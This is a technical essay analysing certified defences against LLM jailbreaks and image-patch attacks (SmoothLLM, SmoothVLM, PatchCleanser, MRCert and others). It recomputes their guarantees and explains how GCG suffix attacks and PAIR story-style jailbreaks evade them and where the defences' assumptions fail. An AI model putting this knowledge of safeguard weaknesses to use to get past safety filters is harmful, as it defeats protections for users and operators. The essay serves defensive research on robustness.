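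α = Σ_i [ C(m_S,i) C(m−m_S,M−i) / C(m,M) ] × Σ_ℓ C(i,ℓ) ((v−1)/v)^ℓ (1/v)^(i−ℓ),

where i runs from k to the smaller of M and m_S, and ℓ runs from k to i. If k is larger than M, the wrapper can never change enough characters, and α is zero.

### A misprint in the published formula

The June 2024 version of the paper has C(M,i) where it should have C(m_S,i). The error starts in a lemma about sampling from a collection in which some items are marked. The proof counts the ways to choose the i marked items from the sample instead of from the marked items in the collection.

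A three-character prompt shows which form is right. If its last two characters are the suffix, changing one character at random hits the suffix with probability 2/3. The correct form gives C(2,1) × C(1,0) / C(3,1) = 2/3, while the printed one gives C(1,1) × C(1,0) / C(3,1) = 1/3.

At realistic lengths, such as a prompt of 168 characters, a suffix of 95 and eight changes, the printed probabilities for i = 0 to 8 add up to 0.0024 instead of 1. For k = 2, the printed formula gives α as 0.0004, but the correct value is 0.986.

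*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey's 2024 doctoral thesis, repeats the misprint, giving the result and the lemma with the same coefficient. Robey and colleagues published a journal version in 2025, whose abstract claims "improved robustness" where the earlier one claimed the state of the art. Anyone copying the formula from any version should first check it with the three-character test.

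The error probably didn't reach the code behind the plots. The printed formula keeps α below 0.001 at these lengths for k ≥ 2 and the plotted rates of up to 10%, so every DSP would be close to zero. But the paper concludes from the plots that low values of N and p are enough for a guarantee, which fits the correct formula at small k. The rest of the derivation for character swaps holds once the coefficient is replaced.

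The companion formula for contiguous patches has a smaller fault. When the patch is longer than the suffix, the formula allows the patch to overlap more characters than the suffix has. This has no effect at the usual settings, where the suffix is much longer than the patch.

### A worked example

The paper's averages for the suffixes made against Llama2 are m = 168 and m_S = 95, and its alphabet has v = 100 printable characters. At p = 5%, M = ⌊8.4⌋ = 8.

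The case k = 8 needs only a pocket calculator. All eight positions must fall in the suffix, which has probability

(95/168) × (94/167) × … × (88/161) ≈ 0.00915,

and all eight characters must really change, which has probability 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923. The product is α ≈ 0.0084.

The other values need the full sum. The table uses the corrected formula and counts ties as defences.

| k | α | DSP, N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
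|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.9998 | 0.9994 | > 0.9999 | > 0.9999 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 0.994 | 0.984 | > 0.9999 | > 0.9999 |
| 4 | 0.763 | 0.944 | 0.858 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.749 | 0.499 | 0.622 | 0.586 |
| 6 | 0.232 | 0.409 | 0.136 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 0.066 | 0.127 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | < 0.0001 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.0002 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

On average about 4.5 of the eight changes fall in the suffix, so α drops from nearly one to nearly zero as k passes that number. The vote makes the drop steeper. With ten copies, the defence stops an attack that breaks after four changes 98.5% of the time, but stops one that needs six changes 6% of the time. A stated DSP of 0.98 therefore depends mostly on k, and an error of two characters in k can reduce it to about 0.06.

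In the row for k = 5, α is so close to one half that changing the suffix length by one character moves it to the other side. The main text of the paper gives the average suffix length as 95, and an appendix gives it as 96. With 95, α is 0.499, and with 96 it is 0.514. As the number of copies N grows, the DSP tends to zero in the first case and to one in the second, though N would have to be extremely large for the DSP to get close to zero in the first. For practical values of N, the DSP is mediocre in both cases.

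Raising p to 10% means the wrapper changes 16 characters, and α rises from 0.008 to 0.78 for k = 8. With ten copies, the DSP is then about 0.99.

The type of change also matters. An eight-character patch can start at 161 places in this prompt, and at 88 of them it lies wholly inside the suffix, where it usually changes all eight characters. α therefore varies little with k, from 0.58 for k = 2 to 0.56 for k = 5 and 0.50 for k = 8. A patch works much less well than scattered swaps against fragile suffixes, but much better against sturdy ones. A defender who doesn't know k might prefer the patch for this consistency, but voting adds little when α is so close to one half.

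### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation is short enough to see where each assumption enters.

The calculation applies to suffix attacks. It assumes that the request itself contains no attack and that the suffix has a known length, on which α depends. A jailbreak written as a story has no suffix, so k and m_S are undefined for it.

The calculation also assumes one sharp threshold that is the same for every combination of k positions and every choice of new characters. In a real suffix, some characters may matter far more than others.

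The third assumption is that damage to the request G has no effect on whether the attack works. The definition of k-instability keeps G intact and changes only the suffix, but SmoothLLM changes the whole prompt. In the worked example, about 3.5 of the eight changes land in the request. Robey and colleagues make the assumption midway through the proof, when they replace G with its altered version and keep the same condition. A garbled request might well make a harmful reply less likely, in which case the DSP is too low. A later guarantee allows for harm in the other direction with a second error term, μ.

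The binomial formula requires the copies to be independent and to share one α. This is the easiest condition to meet, because the wrapper draws its random changes independently. If the chatbot's replies are also random, the formula still works as long as each reply is generated separately and α is averaged over the chatbot's randomness too. The formal definition of SmoothLLM returns the model's output on a copy that agreed with the vote, while the pseudocode returns the reply already stored for that copy. Software should return the stored reply, because querying the model again could produce a harmful reply to a copy that had passed.

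Finally, the judge has to classify replies correctly. For the GCG suffixes, Robey and colleagues counted a reply as a jailbreak if it contained no phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The list for open models also includes "Hello!", so a reply that begins with "Hello!" and then complies would count as a refusal.

The proof also fixes the vote threshold at one half. The paper describes a variant with a different threshold that answers the unchanged prompt after a favourable vote, and the DSP of this variant needs a separate calculation.

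### The measurements behind the assumption

The evidence that suffixes are fragile dates from 2023 and 2024 and covers two small open models, Vicuna (13 billion parameters) and Llama2 (7 billion). Robey and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps on requests from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and obtained 500 suffixes for each model. They then altered 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the characters in each suffix and left the request unchanged. The attack success rate at least halved at nearly every setting, and at 10% it fell below 1% for some kinds of change. AdvBench is also less varied than its size suggests, since by the paper's count 24 of its requests ask for much the same bomb-making instructions.

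These results are good evidence that GCG suffixes are fragile, but they don't justify the small values of k that produce a high DSP. The paper treats the experiment as an approximate test of k-instability with k = ⌊pm⌋, where m is the length of the whole prompt. Because the experiment altered only the suffix, k should be calculated from the suffix length, m_S. For Llama2, 10% of the suffix is nine characters. If the result below 1% applies to swaps, as stated in the figure caption, nearly all suffixes break after about nine random changes, which supports k = 9.

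With k = 9 the guarantee is weak. At p = 5% the wrapper changes only eight characters, so the calculated DSP is zero. At p = 10%, α is 0.60 and ten copies give a DSP of 0.83. The defence performed better in measurements, where swaps with more than six copies reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for both models. Many suffixes evidently break well before nine changes, which a calculation using a single worst-case k does not take into account.

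The tests with two copies allow a sharper check, because there the attack must succeed on both. All of them used p = 10%.

| Model | Undefended ASR | Swaps, measured | Swaps, calculated | Patches, measured | Patches, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 (k = 8) | 52% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 11.0% | 9% |
| Vicuna (k = 10) | 98% | 13.9% | 16% | 39.8% | 16% |

The calculated columns use the average lengths (179 and 106 characters for Vicuna) and the whole-number k that best fits the result for swaps. One threshold reproduces both results fairly well for Llama2, but not for Vicuna. No threshold up to 17, the length of the patch, gives Vicuna a success rate above 28% for patches. Either some suffixes survived every patch, or the phrase-matching judge counted harmless replies to damaged requests as jailbreaks. The success rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

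The Llama2 fit also fails at a lower perturbation rate. With k = 8 and p = 5%, α is 0.008 and SmoothLLM should have almost no effect, yet in the experiments it halved the attack success rate. The simplest reading is that suffixes differ from one another and each becomes less likely to work as more characters change, rather than all failing at the same sharp threshold. The paper fairly calls k-instability a simplifying assumption, since it explains why the defence works but doesn't predict how often.

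For the headline results, Robey and colleagues ran 30 combinations of N and p and plotted the one that performed best. Choosing a setting on the same attacks used to evaluate it makes the result look better than it would on new attacks. A more informative comparison fixed N at 10 and p at 5%. On JBB-Behaviors, a standard set of 100 harmful requests, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from 58% to 1% on Vicuna and from 34% to 1% on GPT-3.5. On Llama2 and GPT-4, the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time without a defence, so those results provide little evidence about how well SmoothLLM works. A perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that a language model rates as very improbable, did about as well against GCG. The attack's average success rate over the four models was 0.5% with the filter and 0.75% with SmoothLLM.

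The same comparison included PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request as a story or an appeal to authority until the target complies. SmoothLLM lowered PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5 and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. PAIR's average success rate was lower with SmoothLLM than with the filter (21% compared with 36%). The DSP formula does not cover this attack, however, because PAIR prompts have no suffix. On Vicuna, nearly half the requests still succeeded at a setting where the formula with k = 2 gives an attack about a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

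## Allowing for an attack whose location is unknown

The formula for SmoothLLM assumes that random changes outside the attack don't affect whether the attack works. Sun and colleagues drop that assumption for SmoothVLM, which masks random pixels over the whole picture. Its guarantee subtracts an error term, μ, in case the damaged background helps the attacker. Another error term, ε, allows for patches that keep working after the masking should have broken them. Both terms make the guarantee more realistic than SmoothLLM's, but using it requires values for both, and the paper reports none for μ.

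### The two assumptions

SmoothVLM states the instability threshold as a share q of the patch's pixels. For a patch with m rows of n pixels, the threshold is therefore k = ⌈qmn⌉ pixels.

The first assumption is that if masking changes at least k pixels inside the patch and leaves the rest of the picture intact, the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. When ε = 0, this is the half of k-instability that SmoothLLM's guarantee requires.

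The second assumption is that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε − μ when masks can fall anywhere in the picture. Sun and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that masks outside the patch lower the chance of a successful defence by at most μ.

As printed, the second assumption omits the condition that at least k patch pixels have changed. The proof needs this condition because, when the wrapper masks a share q of the picture, about half of the copies have fewer than k masked pixels in the patch, and the first assumption doesn't cover those copies.

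### Deriving the bound

Let K be the number of patch pixels that the wrapper masks in one copy. The per-copy success probability α splits into two cases:

α = Pr[attack fails | K ≥ k] × Pr[K ≥ k] + Pr[attack fails | K < k] × Pr[K < k].

By the second assumption, the first factor is at least 1 − ε − μ. Nothing is known about copies with K < k, so the proof counts all of them as successful attacks and drops the second term. That leaves

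α ≥ (1 − ε − μ) × Pr[K ≥ k].

The proof treats each pixel as masked independently with probability p, which makes K binomial:

Pr[K ≥ k] = Σ C(mn, j) pʲ (1−p)^(mn−j), summed over j from k to mn.

As in the earlier counts, the position of the attack doesn't matter, and here the size of the picture doesn't either. The bound on α goes into the same vote formula as for SmoothLLM. A larger α always gives a larger defence success probability (DSP), so a lower bound on α gives a lower bound on the DSP.

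The proof simplifies two details. The paper describes masking a fixed percentage of the pixels in each copy, which would make K hypergeometric instead of binomial, but the difference is negligible for a small patch. The first assumption is also about the number of pixels that change, whereas the binomial formula gives the number that the wrapper masks, including black pixels, which stay the same when set to zero. If a tenth of a 1,024-pixel patch is already black, the probability of changing at least 103 pixels at p = 12% falls from 0.98 to 0.8. A careful user would therefore leave black pixels out of the count.

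### A worked example

A patch of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and a threshold of q = 10% give k = ⌈102.4⌉ = 103. The bound on α exceeds one half only if ε + μ is below the value in the last column of the table.

| p | Average number of masked patch pixels | Pr[K ≥ 103] | Limit on ε + μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | < 0.000000001 | none works |
| 10% | 102 | 0.49 | none works |
| 11% | 113 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
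| 12% | 123 | 0.977 | 0.49 |
| 15% | 154 | > 0.9999 | 0.50 |

At p = 10%, the wrapper masks 103 or more patch pixels slightly less than half the time. The bound on α therefore stays below one half even if ε and μ are both zero, and extra copies only lower the calculated DSP. The real α may be much higher, because a patch that fails with 103 masked pixels probably often fails with 100 as well, but the proof does not count those failures.

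So p has to be larger than q, and setting them equal gives a useless bound. This is easy to overlook because the paper's notation changes. In the definition and the proof, p is the perturbation rate and q is the threshold, but in the experiments q is the perturbation rate.

The necessary margin depends on the size of the patch. The share of patch pixels masked varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/mn), which is about one percentage point for 1,024 pixels, so two points of margin are enough for a patch of that size. With the same q and p = 12%, Pr[K ≥ k] is only 0.84 for a 16 × 16 patch and 0.66 for an 8 × 8 patch. The bound is weaker for small patches, although a small patch is presumably a weaker attack.

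Once p reaches 15%, the count is no longer a concern for the larger patch, and the bound on the DSP depends on the error terms. The next table gives this bound for ten copies, with a column for each tie rule because SmoothVLM's definition and pseudocode use different ones.

| ε + μ | Bound on α | DSP if a tie stops the attack | DSP if a tie lets it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | > 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
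| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.980 | 0.922 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.905 | 0.751 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.738 | 0.504 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.623 | 0.377 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.496 | 0.262 |

A stated DSP for SmoothVLM means little without a value for μ. Suppose tests have shown that ε = 0.05. The guarantee is strong if μ is 0.10, but if μ is 0.30, about one attack in ten gets through under the more lenient tie rule and one in four under the stricter one. If μ is 0.45 or more, the bound on α is at most one half, and the guarantee gives no real assurance however many copies the wrapper makes.

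### Which probability ε bounds

The definition requires an inequality containing a probability to hold for any masked patch with at least k changed pixels. It doesn't specify which random event the probability refers to, and there are at least three candidates.

If the masked patch is fixed, the only randomness left is in how the model generates its reply. If the model always gives the same reply to the same picture, each masked patch either always succeeds or always fails, so ε can be less than one only if every sufficiently masked patch fails. This is the strict assumption that ε was meant to relax.

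The probability could also be taken over the random masks, with the attack held fixed. The proof requires this reading because the vote formula describes repeated random draws on a single attacked picture.

The third possibility is that ε is a share of attacks, which is what the paper's own evidence measures. When Sun and colleagues masked enough pixels inside the patches of 300 attacked pictures, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to about 5%. That figure can't be used directly as ε in the formula. Suppose 95% of attacks fail under every mask and 5% survive every mask. The measured rate is 5%, and by the formula, with μ = 0 and p = 15%, ten copies would stop an attack more than 99.99% of the time. But 5% of attacks would succeed on every attempt, because voting can't help when all the copies give the same wrong result. The formula is right only if each individual attack fails at least 95%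 of the time.

### Measuring μ

μ concerns only whether the attack gets through. If masking makes the model mistake a van for a bus, the answer is worse, but the attacker has gained nothing and μ is unaffected.

Masking the background could help the attacker, because what remains of the patch may dominate the answer when part of the scene is missing. It could also hurt the attacker, who optimised the patch together with that background. In that case the true loss is negative, and setting μ to zero is safe. The paper contains no test that separates these effects.

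Such a test is simple, because whoever builds the attacked pictures knows where the patches are. For each picture, draw random masks over the whole image at the intended p and keep those with at least k masked pixels in the patch. Then run the model on three versions of the picture:

- only the part of the mask inside the patch
- only the part outside the patch
- the whole mask

The estimate of μ is the share of attacks stopped with the first version minus the share stopped with the third. If masking the patch alone stops the attack on 96 of 100 copies and the whole mask stops it on 89, the estimates for that picture are ε = 0.04 and μ = 0.07. The second version helps explain the result by showing whether damage to the background disturbs an intact patch. Using the same masks for all three versions reduces chance variation.

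The assumption is that the loss is *at most* μ, so it has to hold for the worst picture and question that the guarantee covers. A single average over all the pictures isn't enough to show this.

The loss probably varies a good deal between pictures. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) used a square mask to hide 8% of each small photograph of a road sign. The error rate was about 3% with the mask at the border and 50–59% with it over the centre, where it hid the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment used solid blocks and measured ordinary mistakes. Scattered masks would leave the digits partly legible. But it shows that the error rate from hiding a given number of pixels can vary more than tenfold with what those pixels show.

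The question matters for the same reason. Very little of the background is enough to answer "Is this indoors or outdoors?", while the answer to "What is the number on the bus?" may depend on a few dozen pixels.

μ may also grow with p, which limits how far an operator should raise the perturbation rate. In the worked example, going from 12% to 15% raises Pr[K ≥ k] by about 0.02. If μ rises by more than that over the same range, the bound gets worse unless ε falls enough to compensate. Above 15% there is nothing left to gain from the count. A value of μ measured at one rate should not be reused at another.

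### SmoothVLM in tests

The experiments used two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and two methods of making a patch. One optimises the patch until the model's internal representation of the picture resembles that of a target image, such as a bomb or a gun. The other optimises it until the model is likely to write text from a collection of harmful text. Both methods require full access to the model.

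With ten copies, Sun and colleagues kept the ASR on their 300 attacked pictures under 5%, and with enough masking it came close to zero. Masking worked more reliably than shuffling a pixel's colour values. If 15 of 300 attacks succeed, the 95% range for similar attacks is about 3% to 8%. If none succeed, the upper end is still 1.3%. (A separate test, with attackers who optimised against the masks, raises different questions.)

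These results are indirect evidence about μ. A vote over ten copies stops an attack reliably only if α is well above one half, so the masks must have broken most of the tested attacks on most copies, despite the damage to the background. For those pictures, the combined errors can't have been close to one half. This is better evidence for SmoothVLM than the formula is, but it covers only the two kinds of patch, the models and the pictures tested.

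Stopping the attack doesn't always restore the right answer. Sun and colleagues used a language model, Vicuna-30B, to judge whether the defended reply matched the reply to the original, unattacked picture. The replies matched in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases. At p = 5%, the replies were often still distorted. On MiniGPT-4, with little masking and few copies, replies were distorted far more often than attacks succeeded, so many replies were neither the attacker's nor the right one. Recovery improved with more copies and with more masking, up to the highest rate tested, 20%.

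The team also tried two patches at once and reports that the ASR fell as the number of copies grew. It also writes that heavier masking led to a *higher* ASR and cites this as evidence for the defence, so the wording is probably reversed. The formula extends easily to two patches, because K depends only on the total number of attacked pixels. But ε and the threshold would have to be measured again for pairs of patches, since one patch may still work after the masks have broken the other.

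### Counting the bands a patch can touch

SmoothVLM never removes a whole patch. At p = 15%, about 870 of the 1,024 pixels remain, and the defence depends on the attack failing without the rest. Other methods remove the whole patch from at least some copies, wherever it is. They don't depend on how damage affects an attack, so they have no ε or μ.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, keep one vertical band of the image and blank out the rest. The classifier labels the image from that band alone, and its prediction counts as one vote. They repeat this with the band starting at each column in turn, wrapping it round at the image's edge.

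A patch m pixels wide can touch a band s pixels wide in exactly m + s − 1 positions. In all other positions the classifier sees only genuine pixels, so the attacker can't influence its vote. At worst, each touched band takes a vote from the leading label and gives one to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. The answer therefore can't change if the lead is at least

2(m + s − 1),

plus one vote against any rival that would win a tie.

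CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide. With bands of four columns and a patch of 5 × 5, the patch touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands and can reduce a lead by up to 16. If the classifier labels 25 bands "dog" and seven "cat", the lead is 18 and the picture has a certificate, but a split of 22 to ten gives a lead of only 12, which is too small for one.

The method checks all 32 band positions instead of sampling them at random, so it needs no confidence allowance. On CIFAR-10, random sampling certified 50.4% of pictures, while checking every position certified 57.4%. A version that lets the classifier abstain or vote for several labels certified 57.6% of the final test set, with 83.8% accuracy on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, only 13.9% of pictures received a certificate against a 42 × 42 pixel patch, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 44.6%.

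This works because adjacent pixels are kept together. If four pixels are kept from an 8 × 8 picture containing a 3 × 3 patch, four scattered pixels include part of the patch with probability 0.46. A 2 × 2 block includes part of it with probability 0.25, and also shows the classifier a coherent piece of the picture.

The certificate assumes a single square patch of known size, but the votes don't depend on that size, so a user can work out afterwards how wide a patch each picture would withstand. The count doesn't depend on the patch's height, so the proof also holds for a stripe five pixels wide that runs from top to bottom. The proof fails for a thin line running the full width of the picture, because the line touches every band. Two 5 × 5 patches far apart can touch 16 of the 32 bands, so at this setting even a unanimous vote is generally not enough.

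### Two rounds of masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, take the opposite approach, hiding a small block and keeping the rest of the image. They choose a set of masks so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least s − 1 pixels wider than the patch.

For example, in a picture that is a single row of six pixels, numbered 0 to 5, a patch two pixels wide could be in five places. Three masks, each three pixels wide and starting at pixels 0, 2 and 3, cover all five.

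The wrapper first runs the classifier once with each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, for each mask that gave a minority label, it adds each mask in the set in turn as a second mask and runs the classifier with each pair. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, the wrapper returns it. If none does, it returns the majority label.

A picture is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. The row of six pixels requires six checks. Suppose a picture of a dog passes them, and an attacker then puts a patch on pixels 4 and 5. The mask that starts at pixel 3 hides the patch, so under that mask the label is "dog". Under the other two masks, the attacker can choose the label.

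- If the attacker makes both of them "cat", "dog" is in the minority. Its mask has already removed the patch, so every second mask gives "dog" again, and the wrapper returns "dog".
- If one of them is "cat" and the other "fox", neither can survive as a minority label, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back "dog".

The argument works for any classifier and any content of the patch, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

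On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, about the size of the patch in the worked example. By their formulas, each mask is 64 × 64 pixels and hides 8% of the picture. The best classifier was right on 83.9% of ordinary pictures and had a certificate for 62.1%. In a test on 5,000 pictures, classifying each one took about 0.7 seconds. With fewer masks, the time dropped to 0.08 seconds, but the certified share fell to 44.3%.

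The guarantee holds only if the masks are large enough to cover the patch, so a defender who underestimates the patch's size loses it. PatchGuard, an earlier masking method, has the same weakness. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls PatchGuard's guarantees "brittle" because they disappear for patches even slightly larger than the assumed size. Larger masks allow for larger patches, but they reduce certified accuracy, even when the actual patch is small. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of pictures against a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% against a 112 × 112 patch, which covers a quarter of the picture.

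Shape and number also have to be fixed in advance. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, Xiang and colleagues needed masks of six different shapes, and the certified share fell from 68.2% for a square to 49.8%. For two square patches of 1% each it was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one square of 2%. (These four figures come from a sample of 500 pictures.)

The classifier must also classify masked pictures correctly. When Saxena and colleagues combined PatchCleanser with ordinarily trained networks, it certified between 1.7% and 4.8% of road signs. With one network, it certified none of the speed limits and slightly reduced accuracy against real patches, from 76.1% to 72.8%. When the team trained the networks on masked pictures and left the defence unchanged, the certified share rose to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

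### Patch certificates in 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to make these methods cheaper and to extend them to pictures that may already contain a patch.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, placed so that a set number of them cover each possible patch location. It reports certificates for 75.5% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. If the predictions under different masks disagree, the method returns a label that appears exactly the set number of times, or the majority label if there is none.

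This rule does not look safe. Suppose there are ten masks and exactly two of them cover the patch. Those two give the correct label, "dog". The attacker controls the other eight, and makes seven give "cat" and one give "dog". "Dog" then has three votes and "cat" has seven, so no label has exactly two, and the method returns "cat". The theorems in the paper prove that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the vote finds the right label. A single round is enough to detect a disagreement. Minority Reports, a masking defence that only promises to detect a patch, reached 74.3% in Xiang and colleagues' tests, close to CertMask's 75.5%. CertMask's figure should not count as a certified result until someone proves that the voting rule is sound.

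The other recent advance concerns pictures in deployment. PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean picture with a known label, and Xiang and colleagues say they don't aim to guarantee individual pictures in deployment. One could instead check whether the classifier's own answer survives every pair of masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that it never does when an attack on a certified picture succeeds, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label. The band method avoids this problem because its condition works in both directions. A large enough lead on an attacked picture proves that the clean version would have received the same label.

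MRCert gives masking methods the same ability by using up to four masks at once. The table shows results on ImageNet for a 32 × 32-pixel patch. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT is a recent smoothing method.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Certified when clean | Certified when clean and after any one-patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
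| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

In a test with actual attacks, MRCert recovered the right label and issued a certificate for 24.8% of the attacked ImageNet pictures that fooled the undefended classifier. With a 16-pixel patch, it did so for 35.1%. Checking all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. The proof assumes that each incoming picture is either clean or has one patch within the size limit. Zhou and colleagues report that neither VOT nor PatchCURE could certify any picture with two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or more.

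All these results concern classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. PatchCleanser has to check whether hundreds of outputs are the same, and two free-form descriptions of a picture rarely match word for word. The designer of a chatbot that describes pictures would first have to reduce each reply to one of a small set of outcomes, as SmoothVLM's judge does. *CertVLA* (2026) proposes a certified defence for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

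## Estimating the error terms from data

The definition of SmoothVLM's error term ε does not specify which random event it refers to, and Sun and colleagues measured a different rate from the one their proof needs. *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, a November 2025 workshop paper by Adarsh Kumarappan and Ayushi Mehrotra, defines a similar term for SmoothLLM more carefully and proposes a way to estimate it. The resulting bound is correct for a single attack whose ε is known. But the experiments measure averages over many attacks, and putting an average into the vote formula gives the right answer only if the attacks are all alike.

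### The (k, ε)-unstable certificate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable when

Pr[ a copy jailbreaks the model | at least k suffix characters changed ] ≤ ε.

The probability is over the random copies that SmoothLLM makes of one fixed prompt, as the vote formula requires. SmoothLLM damages the request as well as the suffix in those copies, so ε already includes any help that the damage gives the attacker, and the bound needs no separate term μ. Unlike k-instability, this assumption can hold even if a few altered suffixes still work.

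ε depends on the prompt, the model, the type of change and the perturbation rate p. If an operator raises p, more of the copies have many changes, so the operator has to measure ε again.

Let X be the number of suffix characters that the wrapper picks in one copy. It follows the same hypergeometric distribution as before. Like the proof for SmoothVLM, this one counts every copy with X below k as a successful attack, which gives

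α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[X ≥ k].

As before, the vote formula turns this into a lower bound on the DSP.

The proof treats every picked character as changed, although about one in a hundred keeps its old value by chance, which has a negligible effect. The version for contiguous patches has a larger error. It counts two patch positions for each length of partial overlap with the suffix, one at either end. The correct count is one, because the suffix comes last in the prompt and no patch can extend beyond it. For a prompt of 240 characters, a suffix of 100 and a patch of 24, the paper's counts add up to 240 positions, but only 217 exist.

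### How quickly the attacks broke

Kumarappan and Mehrotra used GCG and PAIR to turn 500 harmful requests into attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama2 and Vicuna. They then changed more and more characters, by swaps or patches, and recorded the attack success rate (ASR) at each step.

If all the suffixes were k-unstable with the same k, the ASR would stay level up to k changes and then drop to zero. Instead it fell steeply over the first few changes, then more slowly, and levelled off above zero. The team fitted the curve

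ASR(i) = a·e^(−bi) + c,

where i is the number of changed characters, b sets the speed of the fall and c is the level at which it flattens out. With no changes the curve starts at a + c. The paper gives these values for GCG on Llama2:

| Change | a | b | c | ASR(0) | ASR(6) | ASR(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 0.2921 | 0.3756 | 0.0133 | 0.305 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Patch | 0.1650 | 0.1121 | 0.0427 | 0.208 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

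(The paper's captions and text disagree about which curve belongs to which type of change. This table follows the text, which fits its remark that swaps break attacks faster.)

The paper explains the shape by supposing that a suffix has some critical characters and that each change has the same independent chance, h, of hitting one. The chance that i changes all miss is then (1 − h)^i, which is an exponential curve. For swaps, the fitted b corresponds to h = 31%. If the explanation is right, nearly a third of the suffix is critical, which doesn't fit the paper's description of a "small subset". For patches, h is 11%, perhaps because a block of neighbouring characters often misses the critical ones.

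The curve fit well for every combination of model, attack and type of change, with R² above 0.9. But R² measures how well the curve describes the average over all attacks. Some attacks could break at the first change, others after ten and a few never, and the average could still follow the curve even though no single attack does.

Against PAIR, the ASR fell more slowly and levelled off higher than against GCG. Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute this to PAIR's reliance on meaning rather than exact characters. They plot the PAIR results but give no fitted values. PAIR also has no suffix whose characters can be counted. If the whole prompt is treated as the attack, as Pratap and colleagues do for jailbreaks of this kind, X always equals the number of characters the wrapper picks. The bound is then α ≥ 1 − ε whenever that number is at least k, so the guarantee depends entirely on ε, which Kumarappan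 and Mehrotra don't report.

### Recomputing the case study

The paper gives the example of an organization that runs Llama2 and wants a DSP of at least 95% against GCG-style attacks. The organization accepts ε = 0.05. The swap curve falls below 0.05 at about 5.5 changes, so k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and p is 10%. The wrapper therefore picks 24 characters in each copy, and on average 10 of them are in the suffix.

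- Pr[X ≥ 6] = 0.978
- α ≥ 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929
- With three copies, DSP ≥ α²(3 − 2α) = 0.986

Three copies already exceed the target. Two would do if a tie counts as a stopped attack, as it does in SmoothLLM, since the DSP is then 0.995. The paper recommends ten copies, for which the calculated DSP is 0.99998, so the organization would pay for more than three times as many model runs as its target requires. (The plot that accompanies the example uses k = 8. In that case α is 0.82, and an operator who wants an odd number of copies needs five.)

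The choice of ε = 0.05 also leaves some margin, because it limits the ASR after exactly six changes, while the definition covers six *or more* and most copies have more. The swap curve gives an average ASR of 0.022 over all copies with at least six changes at p = 10%.

### The "tighter" bound is an estimate

The proven bound assumes an attack always works after fewer than k changes, which is usually too pessimistic. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore offer a "tighter" bound. For copies with i < k changes, it assumes the attack fails with probability 1 − ASR(i), where ASR(i) comes from the fitted curve.

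At p = 10% this makes little difference, but at p = 5% it changes the result completely. The table keeps k = 6, ε = 0.05 and ten copies:

| p | α, proven | DSP, proven | α, "tighter" | DSP, "tighter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.99998 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.99998 | 0.95 | 0.999997 |

At the lower rate, most copies have fewer than six changes in the suffix. Nearly all of the increase from 0.27 to 0.99998 comes from assuming that the attack breaks as easily as the average attack in the experiment. A sturdier attack may survive four or five changes most of the time, and its true α would then be below the "bound". The formula gives a reasonable estimate of α for a typical attack, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum for every attack.

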